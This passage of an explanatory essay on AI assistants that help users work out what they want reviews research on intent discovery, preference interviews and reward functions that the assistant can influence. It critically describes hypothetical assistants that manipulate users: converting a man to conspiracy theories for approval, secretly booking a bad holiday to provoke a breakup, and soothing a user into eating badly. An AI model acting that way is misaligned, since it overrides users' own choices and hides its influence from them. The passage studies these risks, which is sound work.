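reward = newly discovered intents − min(0.001 × tokens beyond 250, 1)

A token is a word or part of a word. A 650-token reply that reveals two intents scores 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. Because the length penalty never exceeds 1, a long reply that reveals something always scores at least as well as a short one that reveals nothing.

The researchers trained two small language models to imitate high-scoring replies and also showed them pairs of better and worse replies. The table gives the results for one of them, Llama-3.1-8B. Each score is the percentage of intents discovered within five turns, excluding intents that every assistant discovered and those that none did.

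| Assistant | Creative writing | Technical writing | Travel plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.2 | 49.1 | 57.8 |
| Trained by others, mainly to ask clarifying questions | 37.3 | 45.8 | 48.7 |
| Trained on pairs of replies | 40.5 | 47.2 | 63.2 |
| Trained by imitation, then on pairs | 42.4 | 49.0 | 54.7 |

The gains are modest and uneven. The other model, Qwen3-8B, improved more on creative writing, from 39.0 with careful instructions to 45.2 with full training, and used about a third fewer tokens. The travel plans are closest to the March example, but there were only ten, and the assistants had trained on creative writing. The version that did best on stories did worse than the untrained model on travel. The assistant that asked clarifying questions did worst in every column, partly because the test was designed so that the simulated user cannot answer a general question about something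 she hasn't discovered.

Constantly offering options was also a mistake. Trained only by imitation, Qwen3-8B often gave options or asked questions three turns in a row, and it scored only 34.9 on creative writing. The best version alternated between offering options and developing one of them, which helps because users can form more specific intents only after broader ones. Once the user likes the idea of the sea, she may learn more from a detailed look at one cottage than from three new regions.

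Seventy-five people then wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three assistants. Of those who used the trained model, 84 per cent rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80 per cent for the untrained model and 72 per cent for the untrained model told to explore. If the groups were the same size, the top two results differed by one person. Participants' comments were more encouraging. One wrote that the trained assistant "anticipated what I was thinking", though others found its options overwhelming or "a bit standardised".

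### What the simulated user cannot do

The simulated user can't acquire a want that wasn't in her hierarchy from the start. If spas aren't in it, recommending a spa hotel won't make her want one, however persuasive the recommendation is. An assistant therefore can't learn to avoid creating wants by training with her. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real people may start with no direction and may form their intents entirely in conversation, which would give the assistant more influence. An attractive suggestion could create a new want in a real user, and this would look exactly like discovering a want the user already had.

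We can't tell from the participants' praise whether the assistant brought out ideas they were already inclined towards or gave them new ones. In either case, a writer who adopts a suggestion may feel that the assistant anticipated her. The people who defended photographs they hadn't chosen sounded just as sure of themselves.

The simulated user also never drops an intent once she has discovered it. The researchers checked this assumption against their 75 real conversations and found that users reversed an intent in only four, such as by switching from fantasy to something "grounded in reality". A language model flagged the likely cases and people checked only those, so the true number may be higher. More importantly, these were writing tasks that took about 15 minutes and had no consequences. Someone planning a trip over several weeks has far more time to change her mind.

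Because intents never disappear, this reward gives the assistant no credit for helping a user abandon one. Yet abandoning an intent could be the most useful thing that happens in March. The user might look at a desk by a window and realise that she can't face the draft at all, which would be important for her to learn.

### Interviewing people about what they want

An earlier method, *generative active task elicitation* (GATE), has a language model interview the user and then predict her choices. Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested it in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), using OpenAI's GPT-4 and 388 participants. The topics were which articles people would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid email address. In five-minute sessions, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for people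 to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, for the articles, labelled existing examples.

GPT-4 then estimated how each person would answer new questions. Its estimates were better with the interviews than with written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and people generally found being interviewed no more demanding than writing. A written description can miss judgements that a concrete example brings out. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

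The researchers also checked whether the interviews had changed people's preferences. For each test question, they compared how often interviewed participants and those who had written a paragraph answered yes, and they saw no shift. This suggests that the interviews didn't push people in one general direction. But an interviewer could nudge one person towards tennis and another towards cooking without changing the group's average, so the check doesn't rule out influence on individuals.

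Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, used longer interviews to help people design a feed of posts from the social network Bluesky. All 400 participants first described the feed they wanted. Half then had an interview with GPT-5, which asked about the feed's purpose, then its topics, then qualities such as tone. The others got written advice to consider the same things and described their feed again. Everyone rated the top twenty posts from their first feed and from their second, then said which feed they preferred:

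| How people made the second feed | Preferred the second | No preference | Preferred the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People liked 56 per cent of the posts in the interview feeds and 50 per cent of those in the feeds based on their first descriptions. The interviews took longer but required no more mental effort than following the written advice. Some people who preferred their first feed complained that the interview feed was repetitive, because the interview had recorded so many requirements that few posts could meet them.

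One participant asked simply for news about the Buffalo Bills and the Seattle Mariners. The interviewer asked whether updates should be strictly factual or could include some fan excitement. The participant answered "factual" and marked this as essential, so the new feed excluded hype and banter. The participant preferred the new feed because its information was more exact. The question may have brought out a long-standing dislike of banter, or the participant may never have thought about it and picked the answer that sounded more sensible.

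The interviews seem to have shaped participants' tastes as well as recorded them. Participants often adopted the interviewer's suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them. Interviewed participants also rated posts from their first feed, which they had described before the interview, lower than the other group rated theirs. Popowski and colleagues think the interview probably made people reflect more and so become more exacting. They conclude that people often construct preferences during such conversations, and that an assistant should present its suggestions as provisional and easy to revise.

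More exacting standards could be good, if the interview showed people what they cared about, or bad, if it made them fussier about posts they would otherwise have enjoyed. The study took place in a single session, so it couldn't measure whether they still liked their new feeds a month later.

### When satisfaction proves nothing

In the earlier example, the user came home delighted without having written a word, so she was satisfied even though her stated wish was unfulfilled. The case is harder if the assistant shapes her goal. Suppose it shows her spa hotels until she wants to stay in one, then books it, and she has a lovely time. She got what she wanted and was happy with it, but this doesn't show that the assistant understood her, because the assistant led her to want it.

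*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem mathematically. Its reward function, unlike an ordinary fixed one, depends on the person's state of mind, which the assistant can change. The same action may therefore be good by the person's standards in January but bad by their standards in April.

In one example, an assistant can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure and gives it −100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives every later exposure 100 points. An assistant that adds up Bob's approval at each moment therefore does better by converting him if there are at least three exposures. If only his final opinion counts, one exposure is enough to make converting him the better choice.

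We can't tell from the numbers alone that this is wrong, because they would fit equally well if Bob hated his first piano lesson and loved the rest. The researchers also note that a different story about the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable. So someone has to judge which changes of mind are legitimate.

They compare eight rules for whose judgement the assistant should serve:

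| Judgement that counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | The assistant gains by making her easier to please |
| Hers at the end | Any influence is allowed if she comes to approve |
| Hers at the start | It can hold her to ideas she would have outgrown |
| What hers would have become without the assistant | It gives up on helping her think better than she would alone |
| Hers at each moment, but the assistant may not alter how her wants develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
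| Hers at the very next step only | It can still tempt her with clickbait, and it can't plan ahead |
| One version that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| Every version she might become, all of which must prefer the help to no help | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

All eight have flaws, and even an assistant that serves the user's starting judgement can still influence her. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that served his original ambition would encourage him to pursue it, and then keep him at it while he was miserable.

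These deliberately simple examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. The different versions of the user will probably agree on most things about a decision covering a few days in March, and are more likely to disagree over something like whether she should give up writing.

### Inferring too much

An assistant that tries to avoid shaping someone's goal by looking for what they "really" want beneath what they say can go badly wrong. *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay about AI alignment, gives an example in which a user asks for a nice holiday destination for themselves and their partner. The assistant works out that, with enough reflection, the user would realise that only fear of living alone was keeping the couple together. It decides that the user wants to break up, and books a horrible place to provoke a quarrel.

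The essay treats a person as a set of parts with different motives, plus some process that turns those motives into decisions. The assistant in the example has served some of the parts and overruled the process. An assistant can also go wrong by fulfilling whatever request the process produces. If someone asks for help being more productive at work, for example, it could make them care less about their friends and family.

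The holiday assistant might be right about the relationship. But predicting what someone would conclude after years of thought is different from that person doing the thinking, and people can reasonably want to end their relationships themselves. The booking is also secret, so the user can't object to it. An assistant with the same suspicion could just book a nice place. If it suspects that the user in March no longer cares about her draft, it can include somewhere without a desk and let her decide what to do about the draft.

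### Keeping the choice hers

Varied options help only if they differ in ways that matter to the user. Offering her three seaside cottages at different prices lets her choose a cottage, but not whether to go to the sea. She would have more say if one place suited rest, one suited writing and one was near her friend. The assistant would still have chosen what to list, though, and may have left out staying at home. Assistants built on language models also tend to offer options that are too alike, and Kim and colleagues found that this limited how much their own assistant could help. A sensible first step is to ask the user for her own ideas, however vague, as the feed study did, so that the assistant has a record of what she said before it suggested anything.

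The students' prices for the keyboard depended on an arbitrary number, but their ranking of similar products hardly changed. This suggests that the assistant should ask the user which of two cottages she prefers, rather than whether £150 a night is reasonable. Position can also affect comparisons, as it did when the shoppers preferred the right-hand stockings, so the assistant should vary the order of the options.

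Reversible steps protect her against mistakes that she notices. If she can cancel the cottage until the end of February, a bad suggestion does little harm. But cancelling a booking doesn't undo a change in what she wants. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he can still ask the assistant to stop, but he no longer wants to. A reminder might help her more than a refund: "In January you said that the draft mattered most. Does it still?" She may well say no, but she will be making the comparison herself.

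A user's later approval is weak evidence by itself. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging does, and Alice ends up eating badly and feeling truly content. Her approval would count for more if she still gave it after learning how the assistant had changed her mind, and more still if her earlier self would have accepted that method. But not every change can depend on the earlier self's consent. They also imagine a therapy chatbot whose user at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought, and helping him may require changing what he endorses.

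The user could instead say how she is willing to have her mind changed. She might tell the assistant to suggest anything it likes about places but not to talk her out of writing. Carroll and colleagues note that they can't yet express such wishes directly in their mathematics, and suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes from one reward function to another. *The self-unalignment problem* objects that simple versions of this only move the conflict from the user's goals to her wishes about how those goals change. She may want the assistant to hold her to her plans and also want to stay open to better ones. The assistant's influence could also change her standards.

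Her standards can settle many cases, though the objection shows that they can't settle every one. Most people would probably object to a secretly ruined holiday, whatever else they were unsure about. Most would also want to know if an assistant earned a commission on the places it recommended. Carroll and colleagues point out that people help one another in acceptable ways without a complete theory of how to treat someone whose wants are changing.

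Researchers could also measure how much an assistant steers people. They could recruit many users who haven't decided what a trip is for, and randomly vary which place the assistant shows them first. If those who saw a writing cottage first mostly decided to write, and those who saw a friend's town first mostly decided to visit the friend, the assistant would be choosing their goals for them, even if they enjoyed their trips.
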